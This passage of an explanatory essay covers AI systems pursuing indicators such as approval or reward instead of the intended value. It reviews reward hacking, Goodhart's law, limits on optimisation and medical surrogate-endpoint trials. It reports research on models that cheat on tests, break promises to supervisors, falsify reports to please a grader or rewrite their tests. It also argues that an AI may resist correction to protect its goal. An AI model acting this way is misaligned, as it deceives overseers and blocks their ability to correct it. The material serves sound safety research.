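| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 bits |

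Cleaner labels shrink the advantage, but even when it reaches zero the approval concept fits perfectly, and the learner is back to ambiguity. The advantage also grows with the amount of data. If the developer cuts the error rate to 0.4% but collects 10,000 labels, approval leads by 376 bits, more than it did at the start. (A real network is not an ideal Bayesian, so these figures show the direction of the pressure better than its strength.)

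The calculation assumes that the 40 errors follow a pattern. If the raters had clicked the wrong button by accident 40 times, knowing what they liked would not help to predict the errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on how much this matters. Simple classifiers (the students) learned from labels produced by weaker classifiers (the supervisors), which used only some of the students' features. The students could therefore reproduce the supervisors' errors exactly, and they ended up little more accurate than the supervisors. When the labels were equally inaccurate but the errors were random, the students became substantially more accurate than the labels.

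Raters presumably make both kinds of error, and the patterned kind can be concentrated in a few places. *CleanRM* (2026) lets the chance of a wrong label vary between answers, and proves that where this chance is high, ordinary training pushes a reward model to memorise the wrong labels. If 50 of the 1,000 answers were flattering and unhelpful, and raters approved of 40 of them, those 40 wrong labels would be 4% of the total but 80% of the labels on flattering, unhelpful answers. Adding more answers of this kind would help if the problem were ambiguity, but here it would only strengthen the evidence favouring approval as the goal.

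The developer also can't find the 40 answers by studying the training record more closely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses training in which an automatic checker, called a verifier, decides which answers earn reward. Even a complete record of the prompts, answers, labels and changes to the network is consistent with more than one account of which answers were truly correct, so someone has to check at least some answers by other means.

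Still, a better fit doesn't prove that the system will pursue approval in general. The rule "be helpful, but agree with people's opinions" also predicts all 1,000 labels. A system that learned this rule would flatter its users, but it wouldn't necessarily hide a failed test to keep them pleased. Label error is therefore evidence against the system learning a pure concept of helpfulness, but whether it learns to pursue approval or learns this rule depends on inductive bias.

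*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) trained reward models on preferences generated by a known "true" reward. Even when these preference labels had no errors, choosing the answers that the reward models scored highest could lower the true reward. Adding errors to the labels made the problem worse. This result concerns the reward models' mistakes, not the goals of the system that gives the answers.

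In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal and colleagues asked a model to write code under instructions that encouraged it to cheat on tests, discarded the solutions that cheated, and trained the model on the rest without the instructions. The model became more inclined to cheat, even though it had trained only on honest solutions. A likely reason is that the reasoning written alongside the solutions still carried traces of the instructions. Selecting solutions by outcome had not removed reasoning aimed at the indicator, which here was passing the tests. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests.

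With deployed systems, it can be hard to tell which argument applies. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, gave detailed advice on shoplifting although OpenAI had trained it to be harmless. Shah and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen few harmful requests in training, so training didn't settle whether it should always be informative or only when that was harmless. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred harmful answers, in which case the problem was in the labels. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed.

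### Recent tests on language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a version of the CoinRun experiment for language models. They turned 1,266 school-level maths problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A. The reward went only to correct answers, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the answers shuffled.

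The small Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 99% of the test questions and got about 26% right, roughly the same as guessing. A copy trained on shuffled answers got 67% right. The larger Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%. But some larger Qwen models stayed accurate after the same training, so size alone did not determine which models learned the shortcut.

The failing models could still do maths. Qwen2.5-3B often worked out the right number and then chose A. A judge model found this on about 66% of questions, while a stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, found it on 19%. Later training on shuffled answers repaired some models, but others kept choosing A, especially on unrelated subjects such as biology and management.

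"Always choose A" is a much cruder target than human approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied something closer to an indicator concept. They asked whether models aim at the judgement of the grader, the automated process that scores their work in training. To create conflict cases, they changed what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, and a second copy on documents describing the reverse.

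They applied this to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish the task only by using it.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
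|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot's behavior depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' harmless style choices also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences, though the evidence for an increase was mixed on some evaluations.

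These are the most direct signs so far that reinforcement learning can move a language model towards the judgement that produces its reward. The o3 run may have involved both ambiguity and label error, so these results don't show which was responsible. The test also can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself.

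### Concepts the model already has

The main counter-argument is that a CoinRun agent starts with no concept of a coin, whereas a language model has read an enormous amount about happiness, health and help during pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning in which it learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then only has to attach a goal to an existing concept, which takes few bits in the terms used above and may require much less change than building a new concept.

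Burns and colleagues argue that if a model can write complicated code, it should also have a good sense of whether the code does what the user asked, so imperfect supervision may be enough to bring that knowledge out. Similarly, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites growing evidence that much of a model's competence is present before later training, and argues that the difficulty is eliciting it reliably. In a mathematical model from *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a pretrained student learns from a less able teacher and keeps a difficult skill that the teacher never had, although too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget the skill.

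Burns and colleagues' own experiments gave mixed evidence. They trained versions of GPT-4 on labels from much weaker models. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a roughly GPT-2-level model typically recovered half the performance gap between that supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Larger student models also copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did, as one would hope if they were relying on their own concepts. But on predicting which answers people preferred, the task closest to helpfulness, the models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's errors.

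Pretraining also gives a model the materials for a rival concept, approval, because the model has read about flattery, exam marking and customer reviews as well as happiness and help. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behaviour very well, which could make a human supervisor's mistakes easier for them to imitate than a weaker model's mistakes were for GPT-4. The counter-argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that training will build a strange new concept from nothing, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will select the concept of what raters like.

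A model can also have a concept without using it. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested the language model RoBERTa on sentences that it could classify by either a grammatical feature or a superficial one. The model could detect a feature without preferring to rely on it, and pretraining taught it to prefer grammar only with a great deal of data. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) found that further training can help. On two sets of sentence pairs, an early version of GPT-3 tended to rely on shallow cues such as shared words, whereas a version trained to follow instructions tended to rely on meaning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that reinforcement learning favours the features that are easiest to read out of the pretrained network. This bias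 favours the value only if the value is easier to read out than the indicator.

*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, provides the clearest evidence that such concepts exist inside a modern model. It found internal representations of particular emotions that apply across many different contexts. Changing the strength of these representations changed the model's preferences and how often it hacked rewards or flattered users. This supports the first half of the counter-argument, that the model has abstract emotion concepts that influence its behaviour, but it doesn't establish the second half, that a goal attaches to one of them. A representation of happiness can influence a model's behaviour without defining the model's goal, just as a chess player's mood can affect their moves without being what they are playing for.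 Showing that a goal had attached to the concept would require cases where the signs of someone's happiness conflict with the happiness itself, and the model gives up a sign for the sake of the happiness.

Even a value that a model already acts on may not survive later training. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers trained a model towards compassion for animals and then trained it further on examples of helpfulness. Its compassion scores fell about 1.1 standard deviations below those of the original model, before either kind of training. Further training on coding left the scores close to the original model's. The compassion may have been suppressed rather than erased. But Brown and Young's maze agents kept some of their early preferences through a second stage of training with a different target. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents' preference for that feature grew stronger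 and they learned less about whatever was new. Whichever goal forms first, whether about the value or the indicator, could therefore help to keep the other from forming.

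## What happens when an indicator is optimised hard?

A system that pursues an indicator can be useful for a long time. If a shop robot can get smiles only by serving customers well, it will serve them well even if smiles are its only goal. This tends to stop working when the system searches harder for ways to raise the indicator or gains new options. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers rely on them to steer the economy. *Goodhart's law* is now better known in a version that *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

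The pressure comes from optimisation, which is any process that searches for options with a high score. Training is one such process, and a trained AI planning towards an indicator goal is another. Most of the results below concern the search itself, so they apply to both. Training can optimise an indicator too hard even if the resulting system has no goal.

### Four ways for smiles to come apart from happiness

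Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

*Regressional* Goodhart happens because choosing the highest scores also tends to choose large errors. Suppose smiling and happiness are both normally distributed and have a correlation of .32, the figure Barrett and colleagues reported for the intensity of faces and emotions. People who smile 3 standard deviations more than average will be, on average, about 0.96 standard deviations (.32 × 3) happier than average. The rest of their smiling comes from politeness, habit and so on. This happens with any inexact measure, but the effect is mild, since the people who smile most are still happier on average than the others.

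*Extremal* Goodhart happens when very high scores come from situations unlike the ones people studied. Someone who smiles for twenty minutes an hour may well be happier than someone who smiles for five, but a person who smiles all day without a break probably has something wrong with them. Yudkowsky's molecular smileys are a more extreme case because they have no link to happiness.

*Causal* Goodhart comes from acting on the indicator, or on something between it and the value. Happiness moves the facial muscles that make a smile. An AI that stimulates those muscles directly produces the smile without making the person happier, and may make them less happy. Editing the log of smiles has the same effect, but intervenes later in the causal chain.

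*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with its own aims. If a shop pays its staff a bonus for smiling customers, the staff may ask customers to grin at the camera. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the possibly invented story that officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. An AI could be the second agent if it noticed that its developers keep whichever version makes testers smile, and then made testers smile so that the developers would keep it.

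*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection matters here because, with normally distributed errors, regressional Goodhart only makes further optimisation disappointing, whereas the other three kinds can make it harmful.

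### A hundred units of effort

The harm can be large and sudden. Consider an AI that pursues smiles and has 100 units of effort available. At first it can get a smile only by improving someone's life, which takes 10 units and raises happiness by one. Later it learns to force a smile by stimulating a person's face, which takes 1 unit and lowers happiness by one.

| Options available | What the AI does | Smiles | Change in happiness |
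|---|---|---|---|
| Improving lives | Improves 10 lives | 10 | +10 |
| Improving lives or stimulating faces | Stimulates 100 faces | 100 | −100 |

The number of smiles rises tenfold, and happiness goes from 10 above its starting level to 100 below it.

Suppose the developers had tested the AI beforehand with budgets of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 units. Smiles would have risen from 1 to 10 and happiness would have risen by the same amount at each step, giving a correlation of 1. More tests would have given the same result. Every smile in the data would have come from an improved life, so the developers would have learned nothing about smiles produced in any other way.

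The AI uses whichever method takes fewer units per smile. If a forced smile took 11 units, the AI would ignore the option. At 9.9 units it would force them all, and the total would still be about 10 smiles, but happiness would fall by about 10 instead of rising by 10. A developer who watched only the smiles would hardly notice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly describes extremal Goodhart as a sharp change in behaviour that often comes "with little or no warning". In practice, each smile usually takes more units as the easy opportunities run out, so a real switch would probably be more gradual. An AI with a value concept would keep improving 10 lives, because forcing smiles would not serve its goal.

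### Theorems about proxies

The example assumes that the easy method does harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives the harm from scarcity. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. The AI's objective includes only some of these attributes. If the AI's search settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the AI could still move resources from that attribute to one the objective includes.

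Their main theorem assumes, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, when each further increase in an attribute adds less utility relative to the resources it takes. Under this assumption, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes people's total utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

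The loss can be unlimited only if something like misery can keep getting worse while the AI gains from it. In one of the paper's examples, the designers of a system that recommends content care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. If no amount can go below zero, the best division is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system told only about revenue and engagement would raise those two to about 7.1 each and drive the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1, which is a real loss but hardly a catastrophe.

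Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe however the search proceeds. They call a proxy *hackable* if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose a robot has three policies. Doing nothing produces 0 smiles and 0 happiness, telling jokes produces 8 smiles and 4 units of happiness, and solving people's problems produces 10 of each. Smiles and happiness rank these policies in the same order, so smiles are an unhackable proxy for happiness here.

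The robot could also choose at random, solving problems 60% of the time and doing nothing otherwise, which would produce an average of 6 smiles and 6 units of happiness. Telling jokes produces more smiles (8) but less happiness (4), so allowing this random policy makes the proxy hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the robot may use any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. This is true even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. But if the list of policies is finite, there is always some useful proxy that is unhackable despite differing from the true reward.

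This warning is weaker than it may sound, because it establishes only that a bad swap exists, and a real training run might never make it. The definition also counts harmless reversals. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable partly because it scores solving climate change below washing a plate, though the robot is unlikely ever to face that choice. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict.

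*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more practical definition of reward hacking. It starts from a *base policy*, which is an existing way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars drove normally. When the researchers trained self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps. This kept traffic on the motorway flowing freely, but the drivers stuck behind them never reached their destinations.

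### When optimising an indicator is harmless

Optimising the indicator does no harm if the system has no easier way to raise it than raising the value. In the effort example, this was true as long as a forced smile took more than 10 units of effort. When the system chooses among many options whose scores contain errors, whether optimisation does harm depends on how often very large errors occur.

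El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat the indicator as the value plus an error, and study how the value changes as the cutoff for accepted scores rises. When the errors are normally distributed, very large ones are extremely rare, and the value keeps rising. But if the error is heavy-tailed, huge errors are uncommon but not negligible, and they come to account for most of the top scores as the cutoff rises.

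Suppose a company ranks its shops by customer happiness, measured by the number of smiles its cameras count. Most errors are small, but in a few shops the camera faces a poster of a crowd and counts thousands of smiles a day, so those shops rank highest. If posters are equally common in happy and unhappy shops, customers in the top-ranked shops will be of average happiness, and the ranking won't help the company find its happiest customers. If shops with unhappy customers put up more posters to cheer the place up, customers in the top-ranked shops will tend to be less happy than average.

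Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give names to the possible outcomes.

| Form of the law | What happens to the value as the indicator rises without limit |
|---|---|
| None | It approaches its maximum, and the indicator stays informative |
| Benign | It approaches its maximum, although the indicator stops being informative among the top scores |
| Weak | It stays below some level short of its maximum |
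| Strong | It falls to its minimum |

They prove that the benign form holds when value and error are both normally distributed and value varies more than error, even if the two are correlated. If the value's variance is four times the error's and the two are independent, about 80% of a very high score reflects the value rather than error. Among the top scores, the correlation between indicator and value still falls towards zero, and a developer who took this as a sign of trouble would stop optimising too early.

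They also construct a strong case, in which the largest errors tend to occur where the value is lowest. Here a *lighter* tail on the error makes the value fall faster, so tail thickness isn't the only thing that matters.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective one should be when the indicator's errors are heavy-tailed. If the indicator and the value have a correlation of .9, selecting less than about the top half could be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about .99995, and a correlation of .32 would not justify any selection. The rule is far too strict for normally distributed errors, and nobody has measured well which kind of error is typical. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that systems that change their own surroundings, such as recommendation algorithms, tend to produce heavy-tailed errors.

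### Experiments with reward models

The best-known measurements come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied how the quality of a language model's answers changes as training pushes up the score from a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, took the place of human raters. The researchers used 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

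They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n*, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The researchers measured how far each method had moved from the starting model by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of this divergence, two curves fitted the gold score:

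- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how fast the score rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation lowers it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), halfway to the point where the gain returns to zero. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), about 37% of the way to that point.

With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. The score is then 0.8 above its starting level. Choosing from 60,000 answers leaves it only about 0.53 above that level, although the chosen answer's proxy score is higher than before. The researchers worked out the formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

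Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised against further before the gold score fell. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the answers became unlike anything in the proxy's training data.

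Their experiment treated the gold model as the standard of truth, so it could not detect cases where raters themselves prefer the wrong answer. With real raters, helpfulness could start to fall before approval does. The researchers also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), documents such manipulation, including models that exploit the biases of an AI judge or rewrite the tests meant to check their work.

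Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with newer models and showed how the peak depends on the amount of data, which the 2022 study had left open. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and chose from up to 8,192 answers. The peak gold score rose in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation between models, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. The pattern also held, slightly less closely, when they added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

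Such growth is very slow. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that the gain can't exceed σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}). Here σ is the spread of the true reward, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit and may do harm. The model assumes that labels come from the true reward, with at most random noise, so it leaves out systematic errors such as a preference for flattery.

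### Limiting the optimisation

An obvious remedy is to optimise less, either by stopping training early or by adding the usual KL penalty, which penalises drift from the starting model. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty gave no better gold score at a given divergence than stopping early without it, though Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on their settings.

Restricting the AI to familiar methods works better than capping its score. If the AI in the effort example may produce no more than 12 smiles, it can still force all 12 for 12 units of effort and lower happiness by 12. If it is restricted to familiar methods, it has to improve lives to produce smiles.

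Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for limits of this second kind. Suppose the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward under the base policy. Measuring each reward in its own standard deviations, they show that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. If r is .8, the proxy gain is 3 and χ² is 16, the true reward rises by at least 0.75. If the policy has to move further to get the same proxy gain, so that χ² is 36, the lower bound is −0.75 and guarantees no improvement. For a policy that does something the base policy never did, such as stimulating faces, the theorem gives no guarantee at all.

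The guarantee is much weaker for poor indicators. No policy can achieve a proxy gain larger than √χ², by a standard inequality. For the lower bound to be positive, the policy must achieve at least 60% of that maximum at r = .8 and about 95% at r = .32. At the lower correlation, training must therefore be almost perfectly efficient.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood sugar control, and on a language model trained with a reward model. Higher numbers are better, and the results for traffic and blood sugar are in thousands.

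| True reward | Base policy | Proxy, no limit | Proxy, chi-squared limit | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

The limit prevented reward hacking in all four cases, but the amount of improvement it allowed varied widely. In the traffic and blood sugar simulations, the limited policy achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward made possible. In the pandemic simulation it achieved 11%, and the best of the other limits tested achieved only 21%. A good policy there presumably looked very different from the base policy, and a limit on unfamiliar behaviour excludes good behaviour as well as bad. If the AI in the effort example had discovered a way to improve a life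 for 2 units instead of 10, the same limit would have kept happiness 40 units lower.

These figures also make the method look a little better than it is, because the researchers report results for the limit strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way or tell when the true reward peaks. The formula from Aouad and colleagues might help, since it sets the limit from the number of comparisons, but they have yet to test it with human raters or on a model trained by reinforcement learning.

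The usual KL penalty can also fail when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite an earlier proof that, in this case, some policy always combines a very high proxy reward with a small penalty and a low true reward. For example, a bug might give a certain garbled answer a billion points, and the starting model might produce this answer once in a trillion attempts. A trained model that produced it once in a million attempts would gain an average of 1,000 points per answer, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00001. The garbled answer would be a million times more likely than before, but KL divergence uses the logarithm of that ratio, which is about 14. Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself, which is one reason Laidlaw and colleagues prefer it.

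Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. One is to forbid the AI from changing anything its objective omits. In their model this removes the problem completely, but the AI would have to avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down. The other is to have people revise the objective at regular intervals, so that it always covers what matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement if the AI wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to the pace of the revisions.

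It also requires the AI to let people make the revisions. An AI whose goal is to produce smiles can predict that it will produce fewer of them after a correction, so it has a reason to prevent the correction. Limits on training don't remove that reason, because they restrict how much training changes the system but don't determine what goal it ends up with.

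## What has medicine learned from treating the biomarker?

Medicine has the best-documented record of acting on an indicator and then checking what happened to the value. A trial that waits to see who dies or has a heart attack needs many patients and several years, so researchers often measure a biomarker instead. This *surrogate endpoint* stands in for patients' health much as a proxy reward stands in for helpfulness. Later trials sometimes count deaths as well, and in three well-known cases the treatment improved the biomarker but more patients died with it than without it.

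### Three trials

After a heart attack, some people's hearts produce extra beats. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that these beats are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from heart complications. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats well. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites manufacturers' estimates that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

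The trial in Maloney's title, known as CAST, tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. Every patient first tried the drugs. Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% could enter the main trial, where they received a drug or a placebo at random, according to the sponsor's description, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

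These patients had qualified for the trial because the drugs improved the indicator. Yet sudden deaths, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, rose from 16 to 43. The drugs may have caused these deaths by slowing the heart's electrical signal, because a slow signal can more easily travel in a circle and set off a dangerous rhythm. Lane and Tinker (2017) review this explanation in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*. If this explanation is right, the drugs removed the harmless irregularities but made fatal ones more likely.

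The ILLUMINATE trial tested torcetrapib, a drug that raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports the results. All 15,067 patients took a standard cholesterol drug, and a randomly chosen half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 34.2 mg/dl in the torcetrapib group and 0.5 mg/dl in the other. LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 21.5 mg/dl with torcetrapib and barely changed without it. The researchers planned to follow patients for 4.5 years but stopped the trial after a median follow-up of 550 days because the torcetrapib group was having more heart attacks, strokes and deaths.

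Doctors track blood sugar in type 2 diabetes with glycated haemoglobin, which reflects the average level over recent months. People with higher readings have more heart disease, so the ACCORD trial compared standard treatment with an intensive regime that aimed for a normal reading. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports that the intensive regime brought the median down to 6.4%, compared with 7.5% under standard treatment. But 257 patients died under the intensive regime and 203 under the standard one, and the researchers ended the intensive regime early.

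| Trial | Patients | Marker | Typical follow-up | Deaths per 1,000, treated | Deaths per 1,000, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | 1,498 | Extra beats down at least 80% on the drug before the trial proper | 10 months | 83 | 35 |
| ILLUMINATE | 15,067 | HDL up 34.2 mg/dl, against 0.5 | 18 months | 12 | 8 |
| ACCORD | 10,251 | Glycated haemoglobin 6.4%, against 7.5% | 3.5 years | About 50 | About 40 |

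The ACCORD result does not mean that a reading of 6.4% is dangerous in itself. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares ACCORD with ADVANCE, a trial of 11,140 patients in which intensive treatment reached the same 6.4%. In ADVANCE, deaths were 7% lower under intensive treatment than under standard treatment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ADVANCE patients had started closer to the target, and only 2.7% of those on intensive treatment had severe episodes of low blood sugar, compared with 16.2% in ACCORD. The two trials differed in other ways too, so nobody can be sure what caused the extra deaths in ACCORD, but how a patient reaches a reading may matter as much as the reading itself.

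### Why correlation is not enough

In all three trials the marker did predict health among people who had not received the new treatment. The statistician Ross Prentice had set out a much stricter requirement in the year the CAST investigators stopped the two drugs. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defines a surrogate as a measurement for which a test of "no difference between the treatments" is also a valid test of "no difference" in the true outcome. To make this checkable, he requires that

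λ(t; S, x) = λ(t; S),

where λ is the rate of deaths (or other true outcomes) at time t, S is the history of the marker up to then, and x is the treatment. Once a doctor knows a patient's marker history, learning which treatment the patient had must not improve the prediction. Prentice also requires the marker to carry some information about the outcome. A correlation can establish that much, but it doesn't establish the equation.

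In CAST, the equation holds only if a patient with few extra beats on flecainide is as safe as a patient with equally few who isn't taking it. The observation that extra beats predict death can't show whether this is true, because it comes from people who weren't taking the drug.

Even a perfect correlation with the outcome would not make a marker a reliable substitute for it. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) shows this with two straight lines relating marker to outcome, one for each group in a trial. Suppose that in the untreated group each point of the marker goes with 1 death per 1,000 patients, and the marker averages 100, so 100 per 1,000 die. The treatment lowers the average to 60, but among treated patients each point goes with 2 deaths per 1,000, so 120 per 1,000 die. The marker correlates perfectly with deaths within each group, yet the treatment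 has lowered the marker by 40% and raised deaths by 20%.

A treatment can improve a marker without improving the outcome when the marker counts serious and trivial cases alike and the treatment removes mostly the trivial ones. Baker and Kramer point to a trial of the drug finasteride, in which fewer men developed prostate cancer but a larger share of the cancers were high-grade, the kind most likely to kill. They argue that a count of cancers could not rule out an increase in deaths, but they don't claim that finasteride caused one.

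Under Prentice's definition, whether a marker is a valid surrogate depends on which treatments are being compared. He suggests that blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but is unlikely to be one when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a record of how much people smoke could be used to compare two anti-smoking courses, but would be useless for testing a pill that protects the lungs of people who keep smoking.

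Few markers are likely to meet this standard exactly. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard", and a reporting guideline for trials, *CONSORT-Surrogate*, considers the criteria important in concept but of limited practical use. A marker that captures most of a drug's effect may be good enough for many decisions, but it is hard to know how much it captures before anyone has measured the outcomes.

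### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call it the *surrogate paradox* when a treatment improves a marker associated with better health but makes patients worse off. For example, a drug might raise a marker by an amount associated with 10 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, but cause 15 deaths per 1,000 through another effect, such as liver damage.

| Change in deaths per 1,000 | If the marker is causal | If it is not |
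|---|---|---|
| Through the marker | −10 | 0 |
| By the other route | +15 | +15 |
| Net effect | +5 | +15 |

If 100 patients in 1,000 would have died without the drug, a researcher who looks only at the marker will expect 90 deaths with it. The true figure is 105 or 115. The marker improves equally in both cases, so the researcher can't use it to tell which figure is right, or even that the drug increases deaths.

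Early cholesterol treatments seem to have been close to the causal case. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials in which cholesterol fell by an average of 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%. Deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. These figures are consistent if, without treatment, about 70 of every 100 deaths would have been from heart disease. The treatments would then have prevented about 6 of those deaths and added about 7 from other causes.

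Torcetrapib is harder to place. It raised blood pressure, which suggests a harmful side effect, but the patients whose pressure rose most had fewer deaths than the rest. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that side effects are an unlikely explanation because they would have had to outweigh the large benefit expected from higher HDL. A related drug, dalcetrapib, did not raise blood pressure. According to *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, it increased HDL by about 40% but had no significant effect on cardiovascular events. This suggests that raising HDL does little good, which would put torcetrapib nearer the right-hand column. It doesn't explain why patients on torcetrapib died more often, which is still uncertain.

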